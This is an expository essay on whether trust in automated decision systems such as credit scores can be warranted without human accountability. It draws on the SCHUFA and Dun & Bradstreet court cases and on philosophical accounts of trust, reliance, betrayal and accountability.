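# Whether trust in automated decision systems can be warranted without human accountability

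## The question and its terms

An automated decision system is software whose output wholly or largely determines how an organisation treats a person or a case. Lenders use such systems to assess loan applications, and public offices use them to assess benefit claims. Often no official or employee has weighed the individual case, so the person affected (the decision subject) may find nobody who can explain the decision. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether anyone can reasonably trust such decisions, and in particular about whether that trust requires a human who must answer for the result.

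### A refused loan

A lender in Germany turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that supplies consumer credit information. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score, which the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) gives as 85.96, and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to name the factors behind the score or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

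The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out these facts in its ruling, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The lender was no better placed to explain the refusal, because lenders generally do not know how the agency arrives at a score. Yet the German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The agency knew the reasoning but disowned the decision, which the lender had made without knowing that reasoning.

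The CJEU closed this legal gap by holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on the score. The calculation therefore falls under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 forbids decisions that seriously affect a person and are based only on automated processing, unless a contract requires them, a statute authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person keeps at least the right to have a human intervene, to give their side and to contest the outcome.

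Courts are still deciding how much SCHUFA must explain. In March 2026 the company announced a new score that uses twelve criteria instead of about a hundred, so that consumers could follow the calculation. Reporters from the broadcaster NDR and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* then found that the company also runs other models, including a separate score for mortgages (Hesse, *Neuer Schufa-Score*, 2026). In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned the judgments in four cases about the company's explanations, and a court in Dresden must now rehear them (n-tv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026).

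Good figures on how often SCHUFA's forecasts come true might have made it reasonable for OQ to trust the refusal, as might some assurance that her own data were correct. She might also have wanted to know that a person at the bank had read her file, or that somebody would have to explain the refusal to her and stood to lose something if it turned out to be baseless. The bank makes many loans and can count how many go bad, whereas OQ sees a single refusal and never gets the chance to prove the forecast wrong by repaying.

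### Rules, scores and language models

Automated decision systems come in three main types, and they differ in how far anyone can follow them. The simplest apply fixed rules. A benefits office might program its computer to refuse every claim from a household with savings above €10,000. Anyone who has the rule and the claimant's figures can redo the calculation by hand, and if the result is wrong, an inspector can find out whether the fault lies in the rule, the data or the code. (With several thousand rules that interact, this becomes a good deal harder.)

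SCHUFA's system is statistical. It assigns a person to a group with comparable characteristics and predicts that the person will behave as the group has. The output is a probability, which becomes a decision only when somebody sets a cut-off. Suppose a score of 86 means that 86 of every 100 people in the group repay, and a bank lends only to those who score above 90. Even if the forecast is exactly right, 86 of every 100 people the bank turns away from this group would have repaid. A score can therefore deserve confidence as a statement about a group and still be wrong about an individual applicant.

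Language models are the newest type of automated decision system. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. It can take an application written in ordinary prose and produce a decision with reasons. It also generates those reasons by predicting words, and they may not match what produced the decision.

A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. The cause may be technical, as with a model that has billions of adjustable numbers. In OQ's case, it was a trade secret. Transparency, the opposite of opacity, means that information is available about how a system works, why it gave a particular output, or how its makers built and tested it.

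### Reliance, trust and warrant

People rely on many things that they would not ordinarily say they trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the examples of a chair that one expects to hold and weather that one expects not to turn suddenly cold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* adopts the philosopher Richard Holton's account, in which relying on something to happen means planning on the supposition that it will. A person can rely on something while having doubts about it.

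Most philosophers take trust to be reliance plus something else. They disagree about what else it requires, but many start from Annette Baier's observation that a person who trusted can feel betrayed, while a person who merely relied can only be disappointed. If your alarm clock fails to ring, you have no moral grievance against it, as you would against a friend who had promised to wake you and didn't.

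Trust is also usually trust to do something, which the standard formula expresses as "A trusts B to do X". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of trusting a neighbour to water your plants but not to look after your daughter. Some philosophers think that trusting a person outright, as an infant trusts its mother, is more basic than trusting someone with a task, but the three-part form is the useful one for software because it makes us specify who trusts what to do what. A bank that buys scores trusts, or relies on, SCHUFA's model to sort good risks from bad across thousands of customers. OQ needed SCHUFA to hold correct data about her and the lender to treat her fairly, and evidence that the model sorts customers well may not show that either did so.

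Trust is an attitude that A has toward B, and trustworthiness is a property of B that makes the attitude appropriate. People sometimes trust swindlers and distrust honest officials. A survey showing that the public has confidence in automated decisions therefore measures trust, not whether the systems deserve it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three senses in which trust can be warranted. Trust is *justified* when it is rational, for instance because good evidence supports it. It is *well-grounded* when the person or thing trusted is trustworthy. It is *plausible* when the conditions trust requires exist, which they do not between people who feel only antagonism toward one another.

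The first two senses often go together, but trust can meet one without the other. Suppose a bank has checked a score against five years of loans and found it accurate, but doesn't know that a software update corrupted it last night. The bank's trust is justified but not well-grounded. If a customer trusts a sound system because he likes the company's logo, his trust is well-grounded but not justified. Plausibility is a different sort of problem. The encyclopedia takes trust between persons as the model, and says that most philosophers would accept talk of trusting institutions or robots only if such trust shares the important features of trust between persons. If it doesn't, no amount of evidence about a machine's performance would make trust in the machine plausible, though the evidence might make relying on it very sensible.

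### Accountability and oversight

The word "accountability" is looser in ordinary use than any of these. Politicians and officials apply it to openness, fairness, efficiency and good conduct in general. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complains in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that it has become "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He wanted a definition narrow enough to let an investigator check whether a given body is accountable. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional tribunal or a superior. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can put questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

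Each part of Bovens's definition excludes something. A company that publishes its source code is transparent, but it has not given an account unless a particular forum examines the code and demands reasons. A press release is not an account either, because nobody can question it. A manager who gives orders controls staff but does not thereby make them explain anything. The consequences need only be possible, and they can be the loss of a reputation or a post rather than a legal penalty. Bovens also allows the actor to be an organisation, so human accountability for software does not require a single employee at fault. A firm can be the actor because people run it, speak for it and bear its losses.

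In an Austrian case, for example, a mobile telephone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a bad risk. Yet the information the agency later gave her, including a score, showed that her credit standing was very good. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, citing trade secrecy, and lost in 2019. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) confirmed that a person in her position has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that giving her a complex formula does not satisfy that right.

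The case therefore had an actor, and forums that asked questions, passed judgment and issued a binding order. None of this required anyone to have looked at the customer's file before the refusal. But the accountability was slow. The Vienna city council, which was responsible for enforcing the 2019 ruling, declined to do so even though the agency had supplied nothing new, and the customer had to sue again.

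Human oversight means that a person monitors a system, reviews its output or has the power to override it. This is different from accountability, and the table shows how the two can combine. The only real case in the table is Dun & Bradstreet.

| | Someone must explain the decision and may face consequences | Nobody has to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| **A person reviews the output and can override it** | A loan officer checks every score and must justify refusals to a regulator | A clerk may overrule the score, but no one can demand reasons from the clerk or the employer |
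| **No person reviews the output** | Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment, which an authority and the courts made the firm explain | A program rejects applications from a server whose operator nobody can identify |

Real arrangements do not always fit in one cell. In April 2024 a Tesla in "full self-driving" mode struck and killed a motorcyclist. The driver admitted to looking at a phone, and police arrested the driver on a charge of vehicular homicide (Bonderud, 2025, *AI decision-making*). The law made the driver responsible for supervising the car and called the driver to account, but the supervision itself had lapsed.

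Bonderud's article on IBM's website opens with a line that people often quote in this debate, that a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". The article credits a 1979 IBM training manual, but the evidence for that is thin. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image of the page to a Twitter user who seems to have posted it first, in February 2017. The page may well be genuine, but its date and purpose rest on that user's word that it came from internal training in 1979. The user later wrote that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times without finding the page, which may mean little, since branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archive.

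The line is incomplete as an argument. Even if a computer cannot be held accountable, the conclusion that it must not make decisions follows only if decision-makers must be accountable, and the line includes no reason to think so. It also omits the possibility that the company running the computer could answer for it.

### Three claims

People may find the IBM line convincing for any of three reasons. The *conceptual claim* is that we can trust only agents whom we can hold responsible. The *evidential claim* is that without human accountability we lack sufficient reason to expect a system to perform well. The *moral claim* is that, for some decisions, organisations owe the people affected a human who is answerable for the decision, even if a machine would decide as well or better.

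A philosopher could accept only the conceptual claim. She would think it a mistake to speak of trusting a credit score, or to feel betrayed by one, just as it would be with a bridge. But she relies on bridges, and if tests show that the score is accurate, she would be content for banks to rely on it and for no one to answer for individual refusals.

A bank inspector might hold only the evidential claim. He does not mind whether anyone calls his attitude trust or reliance. He gives little weight to the accuracy figures of a firm that never has to explain its errors, because such a firm has little reason to look for them. He is satisfied once the firm must answer to a regulator for its overall results, and he sees no need for each rejected applicant to have a person to argue with.

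The moral claim can also be held on its own. A judge could accept that people can trust machines in the full sense, and that published tests show a particular system makes fewer mistakes than she does, and still maintain that a person who loses a home or a benefit is entitled to have someone answer for the loss.

The three would change their minds in response to different findings. Suppose a careful trial showed that a system with no one accountable for it predicted defaults better than experienced loan officers. The inspector would have to reconsider if he had reason to believe the trial. The philosopher could accept the result without changing her view of what trust is, and the judge had already granted that the machine was accurate.

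## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

The conceptual claim, that we can trust only agents whom we can hold responsible, rests on a short argument about betrayal:

1. If A trusts B to do something, then B can betray A by failing to do it.
2. Only an agent whom others can hold responsible can betray anyone.
3. No automated decision system now in use is such an agent.
4. Therefore people can rely on these systems but cannot trust them.

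The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks a bank can literally trust a credit score has to reject one of them. Philosophers have mostly disputed the first two. Those who defend calling machines trustworthy try to show that a machine can be trusted even if it can't answer for what it does, and they seldom claim that a present-day program could answer for itself.

### What makes a failure a betrayal

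Annette Baier contrasted betrayal with disappointment and explained the difference in terms of goodwill. When you trust a friend with your house keys, you count on her caring about you, or at least about the house. If she lets a burglar in for a share of the takings, she betrays you because she did not care. If you had counted only on her fear of the police, you would have been relying on her, not trusting her. A credit-scoring program has no goodwill toward anyone, so on Baier's account it is not something anyone can trust.

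The view that trust is reliance on another person's goodwill fits many ordinary cases badly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several. We seem to trust strangers without supposing that they wish us well. A confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill but does not trust her. People sometimes find it a burden to be trusted, although hardly anyone minds being thought kind.

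For Richard Holton, you trust someone when you rely on them from the "participant stance", which means that you treat them as a person responsible for what they do, rather than as an object, and are ready to feel betrayed if they fail. This makes the second premise almost true by definition. Katherine Hawley objected that the stance is not enough for trust. Suppose her partner comes to rely on her to cook every evening, and treats her throughout as a responsible person. If he knows that she never wanted dinner to become a matter of trust between them, he is not justified in feeling betrayed when she doesn't cook.

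On Hawley's own account, the partner lacks a commitment from her. To trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. The commitment may be explicit or implicit, welcome or unwelcome, and it may simply come with a job. Motives don't matter, so a surgeon who operates carefully out of vanity can still be trustworthy. Of the three accounts, software comes closest to satisfying this one, because it requires no feelings. But a program doesn't make promises or take jobs. In OQ's case, whatever commitments there were belonged to SCHUFA and the lender.

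Hawley's account has its own counterexample, which the encyclopedia takes from Andrew Kirton. After his ship sank, a sailor trusted his navy rescuers to ignore their commitment to save officers first, because the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men were struggling in the water. The rescuers kept their commitment, and the sailor felt betrayed by them.

None of the three accounts is secure, then, but the objections to them concern which people we trust and for what, and give little support to the idea that machines can be trusted. Nor does the main exception to the first premise, "therapeutic trust", give it much support. Parents may leave a teenager with the family car, half expecting him to misuse it, in the hope that their trust will make him more responsible. If he dents the car, they may be disappointed without feeling betrayed. They take the risk because a teenager,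 unlike a credit score, can come to feel obliged by their trust.

### The case against "trustworthy AI"

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI". The group applied "trustworthy" to the technology as well as to the people and organisations behind it. Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) objects only to applying it to the technology.

Ryan sorts theories of trust into three families. On rational accounts, trusting people means predicting that they will perform, whatever their reasons. Affective accounts such as Baier's add that they must act from goodwill. On normative accounts, we expect them to do what they ought to do, and blame them if they don't. All three require us to be confident in those we trust, to think them competent, and to be vulnerable to what they do. AI can meet these conditions, since a passenger may be confident in a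 competent self-driving car that could still kill her. He argues that AI fails the extra conditions of the affective and normative accounts, because nothing matters to a program, even one trained to display concern, and people are to blame for its failures.

AI does pass the rational test, but Ryan replies that rational accounts of trust actually describe reliance. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff properly because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his conduct and plan around it, but if they know his reason, they do not trust him. If he starts to behave badly, he will disappoint them but not betray them. Ryan adds that people sometimes trust those with bad records, as when former enemies sign a peace treaty, which would make no sense if trust were a prediction based on past performance.

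The point about treaties is weaker than the one about the employer. A defender of the rational view could say that the signatories are forecasting from new incentives. In Russell Hardin's theory, trustworthy people act from their own interest in keeping a relationship going. The employer is harder for the rational view to explain, because the women's forecast is sound and something still seems to be missing.

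The employer's case also has an awkward implication for human accountability, which Ryan does not draw. The employer behaves well because he would have to answer to the law. If the women can therefore only rely on him, not trust him, the same is true of applicants to a bank that treats them fairly only because a regulator is watching. Margaret Urban Walker's version of the normative account avoids this result because it defines trustworthy people as those who act as they should. Their motives may include "fear of penalties for poor performance", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports her view.

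Ryan confined his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks, and general-purpose language models have since become common. Their wider range of abilities does not obviously weaken his argument, which depends on whether a system can feel anything and whether it makes sense to blame it. Being able to do more tasks does not settle either question.

A practical worry underlies Ryan's conceptual point. If a self-driving car crashes because of a software fault, he wants the manufacturer to answer for it, and he thinks that calling the car trustworthy helps the manufacturer avoid doing so. He does not object to trusting companies. He says that eBay users rely on the website to process a sale and trust the company to protect them from fraud. By the same reasoning, OQ could trust or distrust SCHUFA while merely relying on its score.

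The computer scientist Joanna Bryson had gone further in 2018, arguing in *AI & Global Governance* that nobody can trust AI. She defines trust as a relationship between peers in which one party believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do. She writes that AI is a set of techniques for developing software, and that its only peers are other such techniques, which do not trust anything. Her definition seems too narrow, because a toddler trusts his father and they are not peers in any ordinary sense.

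Bryson also argues, independently of the definition, that nobody should *have* to trust AI, because developers can build it so that others can find out how likely it is to do its task and trace what went wrong when it fails. They can log who wrote the code, when and why, which data and software libraries they used, and how they tested the result. She writes that after every death a driverless car had caused by then, the world knew within a week what the car had perceived and why it had acted as it did. She does not accept complexity as an excuse, because we hold banks and governments to account even though the brains of the people who run them are far more inscrutable than any system that engineers deliberately build and maintain. In her view, developers should be liable for damage unless they can prove they took proper care, and a machine should never count as a legal person, since it would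 make "the ultimate shell company" and cannot suffer from the loss of liberty or property.

This argument is about how companies should build and document their systems, and Bryson concedes that many do not meet the standard of driverless cars. OQ had no log or published error rate to consult. Bryson gives good reasons for not putting people in that position, but people already in it still have to decide what attitude to take.

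### Ropes, earthquakes and failing memory

Climbers speak of trusting a rope, and the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks they mean it literally. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, he accepts that a readiness to speak of betrayal is the sign of trust, but he disputes the premise that only people can betray us. People say that their memory or their shaking hands have betrayed them. A woman who had been through a severe earthquake wrote that betrayal by the ground felt like "the ultimate treachery". She still relied on the ground, because there was nothing else to stand on, but she could no longer do so without thinking about it.

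Something similar happened to Nguyen when another driver lost control and hit his car head-on. He continued to rely on other drivers, and his opinion of their goodwill did not change, but he could no longer stop worrying about them.

He therefore defines a form of trust without referring to the mind of the person or thing trusted. To trust X to do something is to have an attitude of not questioning that X will do it. Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept immediately that X will do it, and also to deflect questions about that acceptance, though strong evidence can still make them reconsider. A novice climber may know that modern ropes do not break in normal use and still worry halfway up the wall. She is relying on the rope but does not yet trust it. In one training method, climbers jump off just above their last anchor point again and again until they are bored, and by then they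 trust the rope.

Nguyen attributes the sense of betrayal to what he calls integration. We let some things work almost as parts of ourselves, as a driver does with a car's steering, and their failure feels something like a failure of our own memory. A collapsing bookshelf, by contrast, is only annoying. He offers the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust, alongside the trust we have in other people, and does not claim that a rope deserves moral criticism.

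Since Nguyen concedes that much, a defender of the original argument can restrict it to the moral kind of betrayal, and he gives her no reason to abandon it there. But the restricted argument supports only the conclusion that people cannot trust a machine *in the way they trust a person*. It leaves open whether they trust machines in another way that also goes beyond reliance.

Nguyen's form of trust suits the users of automated decisions much better than the people subject to them. A loan officer who has stopped checking scores has made SCHUFA's model part of her own thinking, which OQ never did. Nguyen remarks that it is more natural to speak of betrayal by one's memory than by a distant bureaucrat handling one's visa application. His account also shows why the officer's trust needs better grounds than wary reliance would, because she is the person least likely to notice if a faulty update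 corrupts the scores.

Nguyen attributes to Sanford Goldberg the view that anger at a failed device is really anger at its makers. Nguyen responds with the example of a climber deciding whether to use an old rope one more time. The climber wants to know what has happened to that particular rope, not what its manufacturer intended.

Philip Nickel's account allows us to trust a machine while leaving responsibility with the people who made it. In earlier work, he held that to trust people is to ascribe to them an obligation to do what we trust them to do. He has since extended the idea to medical AI. A doctor trusts a diagnostic system when she gives it discretion over something valuable and believes she is entitled to expect that it will serve its purpose. If it fails, she blames the designers. Trust of this kind may still depend on human accountability, because the doctor's entitlement seems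 to mean little if she can't hold anyone to it.

### Obligations without a mind

Companies and public bodies have published many lists of what makes AI trustworthy. The European Commission's expert group has seven requirements, including human oversight, transparency and accountability. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, complain that such lists come without an explanation of why each item belongs. They propose a single property that would explain this: a person or thing is trustworthy to do something to the extent that it has a strong disposition to meet its obligations to do it. How strong the disposition must be, and which tasks count, depends on who is asking and why. For example, a physician's patients and her hospital's investors may have different tasks in mind when they call her trustworthy.

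The obligations of a machine come from its functions. A heart ought to pump blood, and one that doesn't is malfunctioning, even though it has no will. Artefacts can have two sorts of function. A *design function* is what the maker intended the thing to do. An *etiological function* is something earlier things of the same kind did that benefited people, which helps explain why the kind still exists. A knife has both, since its maker meant it to cut and people still make knives because earlier ones cut well. Where the two conflict, the etiological function takes precedence.

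Suppose that the designers of a cancer-detection program leave out the ability to recognise the most ordinary tumours. The program works as designed, but such programs exist because they find tumours, so this one fails its obligations and is not trustworthy. Simion and Kelp use the same case against an attempt to extend Hawley's theory to machines by treating a program's design plan as its commitments. By that standard, the defective program meets all its commitments. Hawley also allows people to be trustworthy by taking on few commitments, but it would be odd to call a self-driving car trustworthy because it refused every destination.

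The account is meant to explain why requirements vary between systems. Simion and Kelp think a credit-scoring system plausibly has an obligation to be explainable, because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their scores, whereas a tumour detector may not, because most patients could not follow the explanation. Their verdict on credit scoring is doubtful by their own test. Lenders buy scores to avoid bad loans, and they kept buying SCHUFA's while the company held its weights secret. If explanations to applicants did nothing to keep credit scores in use, it is hard to see how providing explanations became one of the scores' functions.

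### Whose purposes the machine serves

Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, raises a related difficulty about which functions should count towards trustworthiness. Some programs, such as tumour detectors and face-recognition systems, have the function of representing the world correctly. Many others have different functions. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode is meant to write useful code, and YouTube's recommender is meant to keep people watching. If only representational functions count, AlphaCode cannot be trustworthy however good its code is. If all functions count, the recommender is fully trustworthy so long as people keep watching, even if it holds their attention with conspiracy theories. Rune Nyrup pressed this second problem, arguing that a system may reliably serve a purpose hostile to the person who is supposed to trust it.

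In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) reply by accepting the consequence. They hold that the recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not when it comes to preventing the spread of conspiracy theories, because it has no such function. They compare it to a gang member who swiftly carries out a killing his boss ordered, which counts towards his being a trustworthy *gang member*. On their view, moral objections to a system are reasons to alter it, use it cautiously or stop using it, but do not affect how trustworthy it is.

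The reply is consistent, but it makes trustworthiness matter mainly to whoever the function serves. The gang member is trustworthy to his boss, but that doesn't reassure the intended victim. A credit score could likewise be trustworthy to the bank but not to OQ.

Nyrup proposes deriving a system's obligations from the norms that should govern the social practice it takes part in. A program that took over a loan officer's work would then have some of the obligations that loan officers have to applicants. Kelp and Simion reply that a practice may itself have bad ends, and that machines have long done human work in factories without anyone thinking they have moral obligations. The second reply seems right but incomplete. It is simpler to say that the bank owes applicants fair treatment and has chosen to use a program to provide it.

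Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, doubts that functions create obligations. In Choi's example, a bioengineer creates a woman whose mind is set on navigating vehicles, and she survives thanks to this skill. She has the history that is supposed to give a navigation program its obligations, but nobody would say that it obliges her to navigate. Kelp and Simion reply that a function only fixes how a thing ought to work when it is operating normally in normal conditions, so a satnav that nobody installs has violated no obligation. This reply makes the supposed obligation more modest but doesn't explain where it comes from. Choi's navigator could be working normally in normal conditions and still be free to do something other than navigate.

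Choi also points out that a device that guided drivers well without any obligation to do so would seem at least as trustworthy as one with that obligation. Kelp and Simion respond with an example of two nurseries that have identical records, except that one gives the children a sticker at the end of each week. Parents may prefer the nursery with stickers, but they have no more reason to trust it. But this example works because the sticker is a trivial extra, whereas Choi's device performs the whole task people want it for.

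Song (2023) returns to the betrayal argument in *Network of AI and trustworthy*. She holds that trustworthiness requires goodwill, and objects that Simion and Kelp's account would allow AI to betray us. Kelp and Simion are not sure that their account has this consequence, or that the consequence would be absurd. They borrow Hawley's example of a colleague who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. You may predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but you cannot feel betrayed if he doesn't, because no norm requires him to. If a norm is what separates betrayal from disappointment, then a machine subject to the norms of its function could betray its users.

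A norm alone does not seem to be enough for betrayal, and Choi explains why. Rich people may be obliged to give money away without any particular poor person having a right to it. A poor man who gets nothing from a millionaire can think that she has acted wrongly, but she has not betrayed him. Betrayal seems to involve failing to do something one owed *to* somebody. A heart ought to beat, but it does not owe this to anyone, and Kelp and Simion have not shown that a tumour detector is different. The second premise therefore still stands in the moral sense of "betray".

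Their attack on the first premise is stronger. Believers say they trust God, and many of them think God could not betray them. If that is real trust, then trust does not require a risk of betrayal. A defender of the conceptual claim would have to restate it without the first premise, perhaps by saying that we can trust only someone who can make and keep promises. That test would still separate God from a credit score, but the original argument would no longer support the claim.

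### Whether to keep the word

Ryan wants people either to say "reliable AI" or to drop the label, and to save "trustworthy" for organisations and the individuals in them. Song keeps the phrase "trustworthy AI" but applies it to a whole network of technology, designers, companies and institutions. The network is trustworthy if the technology is reliable and the people and organisations involved deserve trust. The two positions are close in substance. Kelp and Simion make the good point against Song's version that a network can treat a group unjustly even when every person in it means well and every machine works.

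People who want to call machines trustworthy also have a practical reason. Some programs now detect certain cancers much better than doctors do, and patients who do not trust these programs may refuse to rely on them, which would be a loss. But a hesitant patient presumably wants to know how often the program is right and whether it has been tested on people like her. Her doctor can tell her both without settling whether she then trusts the program or only relies on it.

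Giving up the word would have a drawback that Ryan does not discuss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that distrust is more than a decision not to rely. A busy colleague has no reason to be offended if you don't ask her for help, but she would be hurt to learn that you distrusted her. If a scoring system is the wrong kind of thing to trust, it is presumably also the wrong kind of thing to distrust. People who suspect that a system works against them would then have to distrust the company behind it instead. Ryan thinks the company is the right target, and people can usually distrust it, but not when they cannot find out who runs the system.

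Either usage can be harmless if speakers make clear what they mean. A climber who says she trusts her rope does not excuse the manufacturer from any responsibility. Problems arise when a company shows its system is trustworthy in one sense and invites people to conclude that it is trustworthy in another.

If the conceptual claim is true, neither OQ nor the bank can trust her score, but the bank can still rely on it, and OQ's loan still depends on it. It does not follow that a human must answer for the score. Making someone answerable would add a person to trust, but the score would still be a thing and so could not be trusted. If the claim is false, the climber still needs a reason to stop checking her rope. Either way, the bank and OQ need grounds for expecting the system to do what each needs from it, and those grounds might include knowing that somebody will have to explain its mistakes.

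## How accountability gives reasons for trust

A bank that has never tested a credit score may still expect it to be sound because the company selling it would get into trouble if it weren't. More generally, the evidential claim is that outsiders lack sufficient reason to expect a system to perform well when nobody has to answer for it. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill explains in her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* how accountability could provide that reason.

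She starts with the difficulty of finding out who is trustworthy. People who falsify their accounts have to hide it to succeed. Opinion polls don't help, because even thousands of people who buy a biscuit can all be wrong about it. In daily life we judge people by asking them questions and watching how they behave over time. Customers can rarely do either with a large institution whose work they don't understand, so they need indirect evidence.

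### Incentives, evidence and correction

According to O'Neill, accountability works in two main ways. It gives people an incentive to behave well, since managers know they will suffer if the auditors sign off the accounts only with reservations. It also gives non-experts evidence they can use in deciding whom to trust. An investor who can't read a balance sheet can still refuse to put money into a company without a clean audit, and parents can avoid a school with a bad inspection report.

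An institution can provide incentives or information without providing both. A regulator that fines firms in secret gives them an incentive to comply, but their customers learn nothing from the fines. A published inspection report helps customers even if the inspector has no power to punish anyone.

A clean audit gives an outsider more reason to trust a system the more often the auditor fails unsound ones. Suppose that 80 of the 100 scoring systems on the market are sound, and that an auditor passes 95% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones. Then 76 sound systems and 6 unsound ones pass, and a bank that knows only that its system passed can be about 93% confident that the system is sound, up from 80% before the audit. If the auditor passes everything, the bank's confidence should stay at 80%.

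Accountability can also correct errors, which matters even when everyone is honest and doing their best. O'Neill touches on this when she says that managers, boards and shareholders can use what an audit finds to improve performance. A lender learns which of its loans were bad when the borrowers stop paying, but it doesn't learn which of the applicants it rejected would have been good customers. If a credit agency has confused two people with the same name, the lender will not find the mistake in its own figures, but the rejected applicant may spot it at once. If the agency has to hear her and reply, it gets information it would otherwise lack. In the Austrian case of the €10 telephone contract, the customer's complaint brought out the mismatch between the refusal and the customer's very good credit standing.

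### When care pays

An incentive to take care can give outsiders a reason for confidence in a company. Suppose a company gains 10 by skipping checks on its data and loses 200 if somebody finds out. If *p* is the chance of detection, skipping the checks is worth 10 − 200*p* on average, so the company does better to run them when *p* exceeds 5%. In general, the threshold is the gain from carelessness divided by the loss from detection. A regulator therefore does not have to inspect every decision. If it catches one careless company in ten, every company with these gains and losses has reason to take care, and a customer who knows this can expect care from a company she has never dealt with.

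The calculation holds only if the company knows roughly how likely detection is and decides by average gains and losses, with no taste for gambling. The loss must also fall on whoever makes the choice. A manager who collects a bonus this year and expects to leave before anyone finds out is much less likely to bear the loss than the company is, and the program itself cannot lose anything. Finally, the company must be able to pay. If it owns only 80, it can lose no more than that, and the threshold rises to 12.5%.

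It also assumes that the company cannot change its chance of being caught. Suppose that chance is 8%. Carelessness then costs the company 16 in penalties on average and gains it 10, so the company does better by taking care. But if it can spend 4 on concealment and cut the chance to 2%, the average penalty and the concealment together cost 8, and carelessness leaves the company 2 ahead. A customer who sees the official penalty but not the concealment will trust the company too much.

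Penalties may even discourage companies from admitting past mistakes. Suppose a company faces a penalty of 120 if it admits an error, and a 50% chance of a penalty of 200 if it keeps quiet. The average penalty for keeping quiet is 100, so the company keeps quiet. A regulator can change this by punishing concealment more heavily or confession more lightly. American aviation punishes confession more lightly. Pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, and other pilots learn from the reports.

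Finally, a penalty can make people try harder without making them competent. O'Neill and Bardrick (2017), in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, list honesty, competence and reliability as the qualities to look for. Deterrence mostly affects honesty and effort. A conscientious company that does not understand statistics will produce bad scores however large the fine, unless the fine leads it to hire someone who does.

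### Colleagues nobody can check

Scientists often depend on more of other people's work than anyone could check. A biologist may publish a paper with a statistician whose calculations she can't follow, and neither could have written it alone. In the 1980s the philosopher John Hardwig argued that much scientific knowledge therefore rests on trust between colleagues. *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen 2023) calls this the "necessary trust view" and accepts it.

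On this view, the biologist's trust is rational because the statistician is answerable for her work. The statistician has to follow accepted procedures and document what she did so that other experts can check it if necessary, and if she commits fraud, she betrays her colleagues. The reviewers who check her work have to be trustworthy too. Likewise, a scientist may use an instrument she doesn't understand, provided that someone else understands it and takes responsibility for it.

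Koskinen argues that AI breaks this arrangement. She uses Paul Humphreys's distinction between two kinds of opacity. A process may be opaque to someone who hasn't learned enough about it, which they can fix by studying. It is *essentially* opaque if the computation is too fast and complex for any human ever to know everything relevant about how it reaches its results. Many machine-learning systems are essentially opaque even to their developers. A scientist who relies on such a system depends on something that is not answerable, and nobody understands it well enough to answer on its behalf.

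The gap matters most where a result depends on a value judgment. A program that sorts tissue samples might miss few tumours but raise many false alarms, or the reverse. A human colleague who sorted them could say where she drew the line and why. Systems can also fail unexpectedly. One group of researchers printed a small, garish sticker that made image classifiers report a toaster in almost any picture that included it, and Koskinen notes that why it worked is still not entirely clear.

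In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) replies that much AI used in science is not opaque, and that simpler models often predict as well as complex ones. He mainly objects that people can take responsibility for something without fully understanding it. Parents are liable for the damage their three-year-old does, although they often have no idea why the child did it. Scientists don't fully understand their own minds either, so if responsibility required full understanding, not even they could answer for their own conclusions.

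The example of the child does not help his argument much. Because the parent is liable, the neighbours know who will pay for a broken window, but that liability gives them little reason to expect that the child won't break it. Koskinen made a similar distinction in her published answer, where she said that developers can be morally and legally responsible for an opaque tool without being able to take "informed epistemic responsibility" for its results. She added that a researcher who classifies data must be able to describe the basis for her classifications on request.

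The point about researchers' minds is harder to answer. Peters's second reply, in *Living with Uncertainty*, describes a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She can point to the plaques she saw, her training and her past accuracy, but she cannot prove that nothing else influenced her. Developers can offer similar support for a program by using software to highlight the parts of an image that seem to have driven the result, then masking those parts to see whether performance drops. Peters accepts that such methods are fallible and suggests that responsibility comes in degrees.

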